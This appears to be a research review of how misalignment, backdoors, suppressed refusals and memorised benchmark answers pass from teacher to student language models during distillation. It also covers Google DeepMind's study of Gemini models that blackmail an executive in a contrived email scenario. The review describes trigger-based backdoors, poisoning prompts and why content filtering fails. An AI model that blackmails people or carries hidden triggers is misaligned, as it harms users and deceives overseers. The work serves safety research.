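König and colleagues also argue that mild steering can't have been too weak to affect Llama's students, since it affected Qwen's. But at −0.05 the Qwen student gave only one more unsafe answer than its control, and the ratio of 1.00 reflects one extra unsafe answer each from the teacher and the student. At −0.10 the difference was six answers, or about 1.5 standard errors. The evidence for the larger effects is much stronger. For the Llama student at −0.20, the 95% confidence interval runs from 17.5%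 to 34.3%, well above the control's 0.6% to 7.0%.

It is less clear what the students learned from. König and colleagues don't describe filtering the answers by content, so a teacher with suppressed refusals may have given fewer warnings even on harmless questions, and the student could have copied that directly. They also didn't test a teacher steered in a random direction, which they list as a limitation. Such a test would show whether any disturbance of the teacher's activations weakens the student's refusals. The missing test matters most for Llama at −0.25, where 19% of the teacher's outputs were degenerate.

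### Three ways to distil the same misaligned teacher

König and colleagues used only sequence distillation. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared it with logit and on-policy distillation. They fine-tuned each teacher on bad responses from one of twelve narrow datasets, each pairing one subject (medicine, finance or sports) with one task (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text or summarising one). In the medical advice data, for example, a user who feels better after nine months on an antidepressant asks about stopping it, and the bad response says to go ahead.

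Each student started from the same original model as its teacher. The distillation prompts were 240 requests on 29 topics. For sequence and logit distillation, the teacher wrote five responses to each prompt. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored these from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and the researchers kept only responses that scored at least 60 on both. For on-policy distillation, the students answered the same prompts themselves.

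In the final tests, a response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so mere nonsense didn't count. The table gives the average rate over all twelve teachers and all twelve combinations of subject and task:

| Model | Teacher | Sequence distillation | On-policy distillation | Logit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.1% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
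| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 36.0% |

Logit distillation passed on more misalignment than sequence distillation, as expected, because the teacher's probabilities carry extra information. The on-policy result is more surprising. The reverse KL formula suggested that on-policy distillation might pass on unfamiliar bad habits less strongly, but it passed on about as much misalignment as logit distillation. One possible reason is that a teacher fine-tuned from a copy of the student has few habits that are truly unfamiliar to the student, so training can mostly shift the probabilities of things the student already writes. Askin and colleagues believe they are the first to show that misalignment passes through on-policy distillation. (A later section describes on-policy transfer of harm avoidance.)

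Another possibility was that the student occasionally wrote something misaligned and the teacher's scores reinforced it. To test this, Askin and colleagues had Gemini remove misaligned or incoherent student responses before each update, which discarded 15% to 20% of them. The students ended up just as misaligned:

| Model | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen | 36.8% | 37.6% |
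| OLMo | 34.4% | 33.8% |

The teacher's scores on acceptable text were therefore enough to misalign the student. Small differences between methods are not very reliable, though, because Askin and colleagues report two different figures for the Llama student under sequence distillation. Their epoch-by-epoch results put it at 33.5% after three epochs, and their main results put it at 29.8%.

The experiments also show how a student's misalignment varies with its teacher's. These are the Llama results, grouped by the task in the teacher's bad training data:

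| Teacher's task | Teacher | Sequence distillation | On-policy distillation | Logit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 69.4% | 41.5% | 59.2% | 54.9% |
| Advice | 59.6% | 33.7% | 46.5% | 45.7% |
| Critique | 56.7% | 28.4% | 41.3% | 40.4% |
| Summarising | 22.7% | 15.4% | 17.7% | 18.6% |

More misaligned teachers produced more misaligned students with every method, and the order was the same for OLMo. But the teachers also differed in what they learned, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of the degree of misalignment than König and colleagues' experiment, which changed only the strength of one vector.

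### What the teacher determines and what the data determines

In logit distillation, one model can write the text while another supplies the probabilities, which let Askin and colleagues separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of the data. In one experiment with Llama, they took a model misaligned on medical advice and another misaligned on finance critiques, and tried every combination of writer and teacher:

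| Teacher supplying probabilities | Model writing the text | Student misaligned on medical advice | Student misaligned on finance critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Medical advice | 85.8% | 42.2% |
| Medical advice | Finance critique | 85.8% | 42.0% |
| Finance critique | Medical advice | 35.5% | 54.2% |
| Finance critique | Finance critique | 31.3% | 65.5% |

The student's pattern of misbehaviour followed the teacher that supplied the probabilities, and changing which model family wrote the text made little difference. Students of a misaligned Qwen teacher averaged 62.4% when trained on text written by Qwen, 59.9% on text by OLMo and 58.9% on text by Llama. Collecting text from a trusted model therefore gives a developer little protection if a misaligned teacher supplies the probabilities.

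Askin and colleagues also retrained misaligned students on some of the harmful responses that had misaligned them, but with an aligned teacher supplying the probabilities. Misalignment fell from 75.3% to 3.3% in Llama and from 70.1% to 0.4% in Qwen.

The choice of prompts affected how much misalignment passed to the student. Askin and colleagues distilled misaligned Llama teachers on their general prompts and on the MATH problems. On four of the test categories, the teachers averaged 83.3% misaligned responses, and the original model averaged 6.7%. Students trained by sequence distillation on the general prompts averaged 57.6%. With the original model as the baseline for both teacher and student, König and colleagues' ratio works out to (57.6 − 6.7) / (83.3 − 6.7), or 0.66.

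| Method | General prompts | Ratio | Maths problems | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence distillation | 57.6% | 0.66 | 25.6% | 0.25 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 0.79 | 24.5% | 0.23 |
| Logit distillation | 71.5% | 0.85 | 31.8% | 0.33 |

Much less misalignment passed through the maths problems, even though students trained on more than six times as many responses. Askin and colleagues suggest that maths solutions leave less room for misaligned behaviour and so contain fewer divergence tokens. The amount was still substantial. In a smaller logit-distillation experiment, they replaced the teacher's solutions with the dataset's correct ones. The students' average misalignment was 21.8%, compared with 28.0% for students that used the teacher's own filtered solutions. Because the teacher wrote none of the dataset's solutions, it must have passed on the misalignment through its probabilities.

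The erosion that De Muri and colleagues saw with maths data can't explain the on-policy and logit results here. A clean teacher in this experiment would have been the original model, which is identical to the student at the start. The loss would have been zero, so the original model's 6.7% serves as the clean-teacher baseline. Sequence distillation could cause some drift even with a clean teacher, because the student trains on a random sample of text.

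The maths results are better evidence than the general-prompt results that misalignment can pass through unrelated content. The general prompts cover topics such as health, finance and sports, and ask for the same four kinds of response that the teachers learned to give badly. A response that scores 60 for alignment may still be slightly slanted, and a student could learn that slant directly from the text.

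Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears, and the experiments support this well. They also conclude that the data determines how much the student inherits, but the teacher has a large effect on that too. With the same prompts and training method, teachers misaligned on summarising passed on far less than those misaligned on tutoring.

### How students copy ordinary mistakes

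A student that does badly may have copied its teacher's mistakes or made its own. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, separated these possibilities by comparing students with two kinds of control. The first had the same starting weights as the teacher and was trained on the same data in a different order, without distillation. The second was distilled from a fake teacher that gave every possible answer the same probability. They trained over 4,000 models, including the controls, on images, sounds and text.

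Their measure divides the test questions into those the teacher gets right and those it gets wrong. Let $A_{\text{right}}$ be the share of the teacher's right answers that another model also gives, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ the share of its wrong answers that the model repeats exactly. They then subtract the control's agreement from the student's:

$$\Delta_{\text{right}} = A_{\text{right}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{right}}(\text{control})$$

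$$\Delta_{\text{wrong}} = A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{control})$$

If $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ is larger, they call the transfer negatively asymmetric. They found this pattern wherever students had become substantially more like their teachers. Nano-GPT, a small language model that learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, was among the clearest cases. Its students agreed with the teacher's errors up to 10 points more often than the controls did, but with its correct predictions only about 2 points more often. For a student half as wide as the teacher, the largest increases were 6.3 points for errors and 1.9 for correct predictions. Raising the temperature from 1 to 4 reduced these increases to 2.2 and 0.1 points.

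Many students resembled their teachers only slightly more than the controls did. This happened when the teachers were image classifiers that had fitted their training data almost perfectly. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained one such teacher on randomly altered images, it fitted the training data less closely, and its students agreed with its errors about 12 points more than the controls did, up from about 0.2. Students of the fake teacher were often the most accurate in the image and audio experiments, so softened targets can improve a student without any knowledge from a teacher.

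The mathematics shows why errors pass on. The loss combines the true answer with the teacher's probabilities, which have a weight $w$. For a wrong answer $k$, at a temperature of 1, the gradient with respect to the student's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - w\,q_k$$

where $p_k$ is the student's probability and $q_k$ is the teacher's. Training reaches a balance when $p_k = w\,q_k$, so the student keeps some probability on any wrong answer that the teacher favours. When the teacher is right and confident, its probabilities add almost nothing to the true answer.

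There is also a simpler reason to expect the asymmetry. Two competent models already agree on most questions that one of them gets right, so distillation can't increase that agreement much. Suppose a control matches 90% of the teacher's right answers and 55% of its wrong ones. If distillation closes a fifth of the remaining gap in both cases, agreement rises by 2 points on right answers and 9 on wrong ones. The 90% and 55% are invented, but they fit the control's overall agreement of about 75% with the Nano-GPT teacher. A larger increase on errors therefore doesn't prove that students copy errors more readily than correct answers.

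A more direct test used a deliberate fault. Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced every "the" with "tha" in a Nano-GPT teacher's training text, then distilled students from it with three different weights on the teacher:

| Model | Completions with "tha" | Completions with "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Independent control | 106 | 665 |
| Student, weight 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Student, weight 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
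| Student, weight 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

The student closed 95% of the gap between the control and the teacher with a weight of 0.9, but showed no sign of the fault with a weight of 0.1. The gradient formula may explain why the change is so uneven. If the teacher gives a wrong letter a probability of 0.6, the student settles at 0.06, 0.30 or 0.54 for weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the wrong letter becomes its first choice only with the highest weight. The wrong letter's probability rises steadily with the weight, but a measure that counts only first choices would show a threshold. A similar effect might contribute to the threshold in Llama, although König and colleagues didn't test this.

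These results have limited bearing on unsafe behaviour. The mechanism works the same way whether an answer is harmful or just wrong, so a student could absorb a dangerous preference too. But the experiments measured wrong labels and wrong characters on the same kind of data the students had trained on. They didn't test whether a fault spreads to unrelated situations, which is the main concern with misalignment. The students also had true answers to learn from, whereas a language model distilled only on a teacher's responses has no such answers to correct the teacher's mistakes.

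### Comparing the measurements

In all three sets of experiments, students usually inherited only part of the teacher's fault. They inherited more when the teacher was more faulty or had a larger weight in the loss, except at the weakest settings, where the measurements could detect little or no change. Checking the training text would not have reliably prevented this, because even correct maths solutions passed on misalignment when the teacher supplied its probabilities.

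The amounts of transfer in the two studies can't be compared directly. The closest match is sequence distillation on general prompts, where the ratio was 0.61 for König and colleagues' most compromised Qwen teacher and 0.66 for Askin and colleagues' Llama teachers. But König and colleagues counted unsafe answers to harmful requests, while Askin and colleagues counted bad responses to ordinary questions, including the kinds their teachers had been trained to answer badly. König and colleagues altered the teacher's activations as it generated text, whereas Askin and colleagues fine-tuned its weights. Askin and colleagues also filtered the responses for alignment and trained their students on five responses to each of 240 prompts, rather than one response to each of up to 1,000.

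Both groups used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, gave teacher and student the same base model, and trained the students with forms of LoRA. Blank and colleagues found that subliminal transfer could disappear when they trained every weight, so the ratios may not hold for full fine-tuning. Most of the teachers were also badly compromised. The few mildly compromised ones come from König and colleagues, whose 100 test requests are too few to detect a rise of one or two percentage points in a student's rate of unsafe answers.

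## Backdoors and inflated benchmark scores

Backdoors and knowledge of benchmark questions can also pass from teacher to student, but under different conditions. Mansurov and colleagues introduced these two faults into small Qwen and Gemma models and used the same four distillation methods for each fault. Students' benchmark scores rose with every method, but the backdoor passed to students only when they trained on the teacher's probabilities.

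### Two faults and four ways to distil them

Mansurov and colleagues made the benchmark teachers by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The GPQA teachers trained on 448 questions, including all 198 in the test. The teachers for ARC-Challenge, a school science test, trained on 1,119 practice questions and none from the test. Leaked answers could therefore explain a student's improvement on GPQA but not on ARC-Challenge, where the student can only have become better at that kind of question.

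For the backdoor, they trained the same two models on about a thousand instructions. Half contained a trigger, and the response to those was always the same one-sentence refusal. They repeated this with four different triggers.

Each teacher then wrote 3,000 number sequences and 3,000 answers to general questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions written by people. One student trained on the text and another on the teacher's probabilities for the same text, so any difference comes from the probabilities. The data contained no benchmark questions or examples of the backdoor. Some students started from the same model as the teacher, and others were smaller models from the same family (Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-2B).

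The table gives averages over the four students. The last column also averages over the four triggers.

| Training | GPQA | ARC-Challenge | Refusals with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 26.25% | 72.74% | 2.19% |
| Sequence distillation, numbers | 29.42% | 75.09% | 2.12% |
| Logit distillation, numbers | 28.15% | 74.66% | 9.91% |
| Sequence distillation, ordinary answers | 31.06% | 75.90% | 1.31% |
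| Logit distillation, ordinary answers | 31.06% | 75.24% | 31.03% |

### How benchmark knowledge passes on

Sequence distillation raised GPQA scores by an average of 3.17 points with number sequences and 4.81 points with ordinary answers. The 3.17-point gain is only about six questions. Mansurov and colleagues ran their clean-teacher control only for Qwen3-0.6B, and numbers from the clean teacher produced more than half of that student's GPQA gain. The other three students had no such control, so the GPQA scores alone are weak evidence that number sequences transfer benchmark knowledge.

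ARC-Challenge provides better evidence. Qwen3-0.6B scored 50.00% before distillation, 56.31% after training on numbers from the ARC teacher, and 47.44% after training on numbers from the clean teacher. The 8.87-point difference between the two trained students is about 104 of the test's 1,172 questions.

This result is surprising given the research on subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues usually found no transfer through numbers unless teacher and student shared a base model, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters can't start from the same weights as one with 1.7 billion. The effect also disappeared when Blank and colleagues trained every weight, as Mansurov and colleagues did here. Perhaps two Qwen3 models of different sizes are similar enough for the signal to pass. But the result comes from a single training run, and other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on it.

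The Gemma students' scores on ARC-Challenge hardly changed. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the students had little room to improve. That is true of Gemma-4B, which started at 89.42%, but less convincing for Gemma-2B, which started at 77.82%. A simpler explanation is that the Gemma teacher had learned nothing useful to pass on, since it scored 88.57% after its benchmark training, slightly less than before.

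It is also unclear whether the GPQA students learned leaked answers or only how to handle the test format. Their teachers had practised choosing a letter in exactly that format, and this skill could help a student even on questions whose answers had not been leaked. Testing the students on another multiple-choice benchmark would help to distinguish these explanations.

An earlier experiment shows more clearly that test answers can pass from teacher to student, at least when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) used a two-layer version of BERT, an old and much weaker language model. Their teacher trained on the GPQA test questions and scored 95.45%. The student learned to match the teacher's outputs on medical exam questions, then scored 73.94% on GPQA, averaged over three runs. Without the contaminated teacher, the same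 small model scored 25.76%, about what guessing would give. OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available, scored 77.30%. A two-layer BERT can't work out the answers to graduate-level science questions, so it must have picked up answers the teacher had memorised.

The medical content mattered less than one might expect. When Mansurov, Sakip and Aji replaced every answer option in the medical questions with the same string of letters, the student still scored 50.00% on GPQA. The knowledge also survived when they used each student to teach the next. The fifth student scored 72.22%, compared with 74.75% for the first. Larger and newer students gained less, with Llama models scoring 30% to 39%.

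Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, rule out skill as an explanation by training teachers on random data. Such data has no pattern to learn, so a teacher can get the answers right only by memorising them. They then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for some of the examples and tested the students on the rest. The students did better than chance on answers they had never seen, and in some settings got all of them right. The effect depended strongly on the temperature.

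### Why the backdoor needed the teacher's probabilities

Students refused an average of 1.72% of triggered requests after sequence distillation and 20.47% after logit distillation, compared with 2.19% for the original models. The highest rate was 85.5%, in a Gemma-4B student trained on the teacher's probabilities for ordinary answers. A Gemma-4B student trained on the same answers with sequence distillation refused 1.5%.

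The 85.5% comes from one student and one trigger. That trigger came from a method designed specifically to make backdoors survive distillation. With logit distillation on ordinary answers, it produced refusals 57.5% of the time on average, compared with 22.2% for the other three triggers.

Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to how often each fault affects what the teacher writes. Training on a benchmark seems to shift a teacher's predictions at many positions, including when it writes numbers, so even sampled text contains some sign of it. But if no prompt contains a backdoor's trigger, the teacher writes ordinary answers, and a student that sees only the text has almost nothing to learn the backdoor from. The accounts based on divergence tokens and steering vectors fit this explanation, because under both, a trait passes to the student only if it affects the teacher's output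 on the distillation prompts.

The explanation also implies that these backdoors were imperfect. Let $q$ be the backdoored teacher's probabilities and $q_0$ those of a clean teacher. A perfect backdoor would leave the teacher unchanged on every prompt $x$ that lacks the trigger:

$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = q_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Logit distillation did pass on the backdoor, so training in the backdoor must have changed the teacher's probabilities on ordinary prompts as well. Otherwise the two teachers would give identical probabilities on untriggered data, and logit distillation couldn't have passed on the backdoor either.

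Mansurov and colleagues' measurements support this. On prompts without a trigger, the Qwen teacher gave each token of the refusal sentence an average log-probability of −0.27, or a typical probability of 76% per token. The original Qwen model's figure was −4.95, or 0.7%, on prompts with triggers it had not been trained to respond to. The teacher seldom started to refuse without the trigger, but it had learned the sentence so well that it gave every word after the opening a high probability. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities can pick up traces of the refusal behaviour that rarely appear in the teacher's text.

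Sequence distillation may not have blocked the backdoor completely. On triggered prompts, the Qwen3-1.7B student trained on the text of ordinary answers gave each token of the refusal sentence a typical probability of about 11%, up from 0.7%. The figure for the logit-distilled student was 35%. This part of the experiment had no clean-teacher control, so the increase after sequence distillation might have nothing to do with the backdoor. Even so, Mansurov and colleagues' conclusion that sampled text does not transmit the backdoor "at all" is too strong.

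The tests for the two faults also differ in sensitivity. On a multiple-choice question, the model's answer is the option with the highest probability, so a small change in the probabilities can turn a narrowly wrong answer into a correct one. A refusal counts only when the model writes one. Weak transfer would therefore be easier to see in a benchmark score than in a refusal rate, which could explain some of the contrast.

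Searching for the teacher's exact refusal sentence would have given every student a refusal rate of 0%, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests, because no student ever wrote that sentence. Mansurov and colleagues instead used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and it agreed with human labels on 98% of 50 examples. Some students also invented a reason for refusing. When the trigger was a five-digit number, one student declined to list the best countries to visit and suggested that the number might be a mistyped year. A reviewer could easily mistake that for sensible caution about a badly written request.

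Almost every result comes from a single training run, on models with at most about 4 billion parameters. The overall contrast in refusals is large and appears in both model families, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Small differences between individual students could easily change with another run.

### A contaminated teacher can pass both checks

A developer who chooses teachers by benchmark score will tend to favour those trained on the test questions. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma-4B scored higher than Qwen3-1.7B on both GPQA and ARC-Challenge. Training on the GPQA questions would have raised Qwen3-1.7B to 56.57% on that test, far above the original Gemma-4B's 29.29%.

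A larger model shows the same problem. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.27% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.47% after training on 15,000 clean examples. On two of the six, it beat a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) reports that the amount of inflation depends on model size, so contamination changes how models rank even when all of them have seen the test.

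Testing the student may not catch the mistake, because its score also rises if it inherits some of the benchmark knowledge. In the clean-teacher comparison, only the GPQA teacher's ordinary answers improved Qwen3-0.6B, so a developer comparing the two students on GPQA would conclude that the contaminated teacher was better. Inherited knowledge can also inflate the student results that researchers used to validate GRACE and the rank-surprisal ratio.

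Contamination affects the strongest commercial models too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of that benchmark, which has 500 programming problems. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. For some of them, each model could reproduce either the original fix or exact details from the problem's wording. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. It didn't test whether these models pass such knowledge to students, but all three were strong enough for a developer to want them as teachers.

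Searching the training data for test questions won't reliably find the problem. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a check of text rewritten by language models, which flagged any document that shared a run of ten words with a benchmark. In the worst case, it flagged 0.057% of more than 10 million documents. This is a reasonable test for copied questions, but it wouldn't flag any of the number sequences or medical questions that raised students' scores in the experiments above.

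A private benchmark is more useful, because a teacher can't have trained on questions that nobody has published. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) used both public and private questions to test a 7-billion-parameter model trained on problems generated by a stronger model. The stronger model might have trained on the sources of the public questions, a risk the paper calls indirect contamination. Reinforcement learning raised the student's scores by 5.6 and 5.9 points on two public sets and by 5.7 points on a private set. If inherited answers had caused much of the improvement, the public scores should have risen more than the private one. Angulo and colleagues warn that private questions can still be compromised if they are based on published documents, because a model may have learned the answers from those documents.

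### Whether a student's backdoor comes from its teacher

In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, no training prompt contained the trigger, so the backdoor could come only from the teacher. Real prompt collections may contain the trigger, particularly if a developer gathers them from public sources where an attacker can add material. A student could then learn the backdoor from those prompts.

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The teachers had 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the students had 0.5 billion (Qwen) or 1 billion. A meaningless two-letter string triggered a fixed refusal. Some teachers were trained with the string at random places in the instruction, and others with it always at the end. The researchers trained three teachers, with different random seeds, for each combination of model family and string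 position.

Each student trained on 3,000 prompts, of which 150 (5%) contained the trigger in the position its teacher had learned. The loss gave equal weight to the teacher's text and the teacher's probabilities, combining sequence and logit distillation. For comparison, Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher on the same prompts, using answers written by people and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered prompts.

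Counting refusals on triggered requests isn't enough to compare teacher and student. A student that refuses whenever it sees any odd string would look the same as one that responds only to the trigger. Sumit and colleagues therefore tested six other two-letter strings as controls and defined selectivity as

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

where $A$ is the refusal rate with the trigger and $C_j$ is the rate with control string $j$. A model that refuses only on the trigger has a selectivity of 1, and one that treats all the strings alike has a selectivity of 0. For example, Qwen teachers trained with the trigger in random places refused 96% of requests with the trigger and 51% with a control string, so their selectivity was 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, which gives −0.03.

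| Family | Position of trigger in training | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Random | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Qwen | End | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama | Random | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Llama | End | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.858 | 0.537 | 0.098 |
| Gemma | End | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |

When the trigger was at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned nearly all of the backdoor from the 150 triggered prompts. The three Llama teachers had selectivities between 0.09 and 0.61, but all their students reached about 0.91. Choosing a clean teacher would not have protected these students, because students trained without a teacher were almost as selective.

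When the trigger appeared in random places, the teacher made a large difference for Gemma and a smaller one for Llama, while Qwen's students learned no selective response with or without a teacher. When the trigger was at the end, Qwen's student needed the teacher. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a trigger in a fixed position gives a consistent signal, which a student with a billion parameters can learn from 150 examples without a teacher. Qwen's student may have been too small to do this, but the model families also differ in other ways.

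To see what the teacher contributed, they trained some students only on its text. In Qwen, with the trigger at the end, these students reached a selectivity of 0.398, about three-quarters of the way from the score of students without a teacher to that of fully distilled students. This agrees with Mansurov and colleagues' explanation, because once some prompts contain the trigger, the teacher writes refusals and a student can learn from the text alone.

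But students without a teacher were trained on the same refusals to the same prompts. The text-only students' advantage must have come from the other 2,850 answers, which had nothing to do with the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student learns text from its own model family more easily than text written by people, and so has more capacity left for the few triggered examples. If so, answers from a clean teacher might have helped just as much, and it would be wrong to call this part of the effect "inherited". They didn't test a clean teacher in this way.

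Students also learned the trigger's position from the training data. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end refused 44% to 89% of requests when it appeared in the middle. Their students refused 85% to 88% of requests with the trigger at the end, but 10% to 14% with it in the middle. Someone who tested only the middle position would wrongly conclude that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing several positions, giving teacher and student the same inputs, and training a comparison student without the teacher.

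For Qwen students with the trigger at the end, selectivity rose sharply from 0.008 with 60 triggered prompts to 0.513 with 150, and was 0.535 with 300. Each dataset contained 3,000 prompts, so the experiment can't show whether the number or the proportion of triggered prompts matters. If the number matters, 150 triggered prompts could be enough in a much larger dataset, where they would be harder to find.

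Without triggered prompts, selectivity in Sumit and colleagues' students was within 0.004 of zero in every family. This seems to conflict with Mansurov and colleagues' results, in which logit distillation without triggered prompts passed on some of the backdoor, even for triggers not built to survive distillation. Sumit and colleagues gave the teacher's probabilities only half the weight in the loss, and none of their students shared a base with its teacher. They also counted a refusal only if the response began with the exact target sentence. Mansurov and colleagues' students always paraphrased, so an exact-match test would have missed their backdoors. Sumit and colleagues' target was a shorter and more common sentence, which a student might more readily repeat word for word, but they left testing for paraphrased refusals to future work. Until someone rescores their students with a judge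 that recognises paraphrases, their result is weak evidence that removing triggered prompts makes logit distillation safe.

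## Gemini's blackmail and date confusion

In most of the experiments above, researchers gave the teacher its fault on purpose. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026 by Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team, studies three traits that appeared in Gemini models without anyone planting them. The team wanted to know why deleting the training examples that show a trait so often fails to remove it. The post is an informal research update and has not been peer reviewed.

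Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on written responses to prompts, which amounts to sequence distillation when another model wrote them. An earlier post in the series, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, explains why the team concentrated on this stage. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models. The SFT-only and released models scored similarly on tests of harmful answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating at programming tasks, so most of Gemini's safety behaviour seems to come from pretraining and SFT. The team doesn't extend this claim to other companies' models, and one reader suggested that Google's later safety training may simply be weak. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, list both posts under work that Google DeepMind's safety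 researchers do closely with the Gemini teams to change released models.

### The three traits

The first trait is negative emotion, which Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested for in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer for several turns. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 10, where 10 is an incoherent breakdown. Google's open model Gemma-3-27B scored 5 or more in over 70% of eight-turn conversations, while models from other developers did so less than 1% of the time. Gemini models also scored high. One response from Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 7, apologised for "my persistent and frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle". Google DeepMind used a version of this test and reported the average rating.

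Date confusion means that Gemini expresses doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year is 2026. The team gave Gemini 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and measured the share of responses that expressed this doubt.

To test for blackmail, the team modified a scenario that Anthropic had designed. The model handles a company's email and finds evidence that an executive is having an affair. The score is the share of responses in which the model blackmails him. The team calls this scenario "highly contrived", so the rates are weak evidence of how often Gemini would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

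Language models did all of this scoring. Soligo and colleagues had a second model rescore 260 responses, and 78% of its ratings were within one point of the first judge's. That is reasonable agreement, but both models could make the same mistakes. Google DeepMind reports no similar check for date confusion or blackmail. In its earlier post, the team warned that many of the responses its automated raters flagged in real user conversations were probably false positives.

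### Changing only who wrote the answers

The team's method, post-training diffing, compares a training pipeline that produces a model with the traits (Gemini 3 Flash) to one that produces a model without them (Olmo 3, an open model with public training data). The researchers then replace parts of one pipeline with parts of the other until a trait disappears.

They started with the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash and 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data. They kept the prompts fixed and trained students on four sets of answers:

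- the original Olmo data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written;
- new answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro;
- new answers by Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI;
- new answers by GLM 5.1, from another Chinese company, Z.ai.

The student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers showed both date confusion and blackmail. The student trained on the original Olmo data showed less of both, although it had the same base model and the same prompts. With Kimi and GLM included, teachers that scored higher on a trait also tended to produce students that scored higher on it. This comparison was missing for DeepSeek-R1's students.

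Low blackmail scores need some care, because a model may be too weak to see the opportunity. The blackmail rate is a product of two others:

$$P(\text{blackmail}) = P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{blackmail} \mid \text{notices})$$

Olmo's reasoning almost never identified blackmailing the executive as an option, so its low blackmail rate may reflect a lack of ability. The Gemini student trained on Olmo data identified the option only slightly less often than the other students did, and when it did, it was the least likely of them to carry it out. Its lower blackmail rate is therefore better evidence of a change in disposition than Olmo's is.

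Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual SFT prompts with Olmo's. With Olmo's prompts, it hardly depended on which teacher wrote the answers. The team suspects that something specific to Gemini's own prompts produces this trait, such as prompts that lead to frustrated answers, but did not investigate further. The base model seems to matter too, because Gemini trained on the Olmo data expressed more negative emotion than Olmo trained on the same data. Soligo and colleagues, however, found similar levels in pretrained Gemma, Qwen and Olmo, and traced the difference between the models to later training. But they tested Gemma, not Gemini, whose pretraining may differ.

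### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

To find out which answers mattered, the team mixed the two datasets. They first chose prompts at random. If a share $p$ of the answers comes from Gemini and the effect simply adds up, the student's score should be

$$s(p) = p\,s_{\text{Gemini}} + (1-p)\,s_{\text{Olmo}}$$

where $s_{\text{Gemini}}$ and $s_{\text{Olmo}}$ are the scores of students trained entirely on one set of answers. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. Blackmail was noisier and seemed to need fewer of them.

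The team then chose prompts by content. An automated rater found 734 prompts where Gemini's answer or the Olmo answer mentioned a date, and 540 where at least one of them involved roleplay. These are 7% and 5% of the data. For date confusion the team changed what happened to the date prompts, and for blackmail the roleplay prompts:

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the student show the trait? |
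|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| Olmo data | Gemini | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Gemini | Olmo data | Yes |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo data | No |

Choosing the prompts that mention dates had a much larger effect than the formula predicts for the same number of prompts chosen at random, both when Gemini's answers were added and when they were replaced. If students trained only on Gemini's answers expressed date confusion 40% of the time and students trained only on Olmo data never did (both figures are invented), then adding 734 random Gemini answers to Olmo data should produce a rate of about 3%, and replacing that many should only lower the rate from 40% to 37%.

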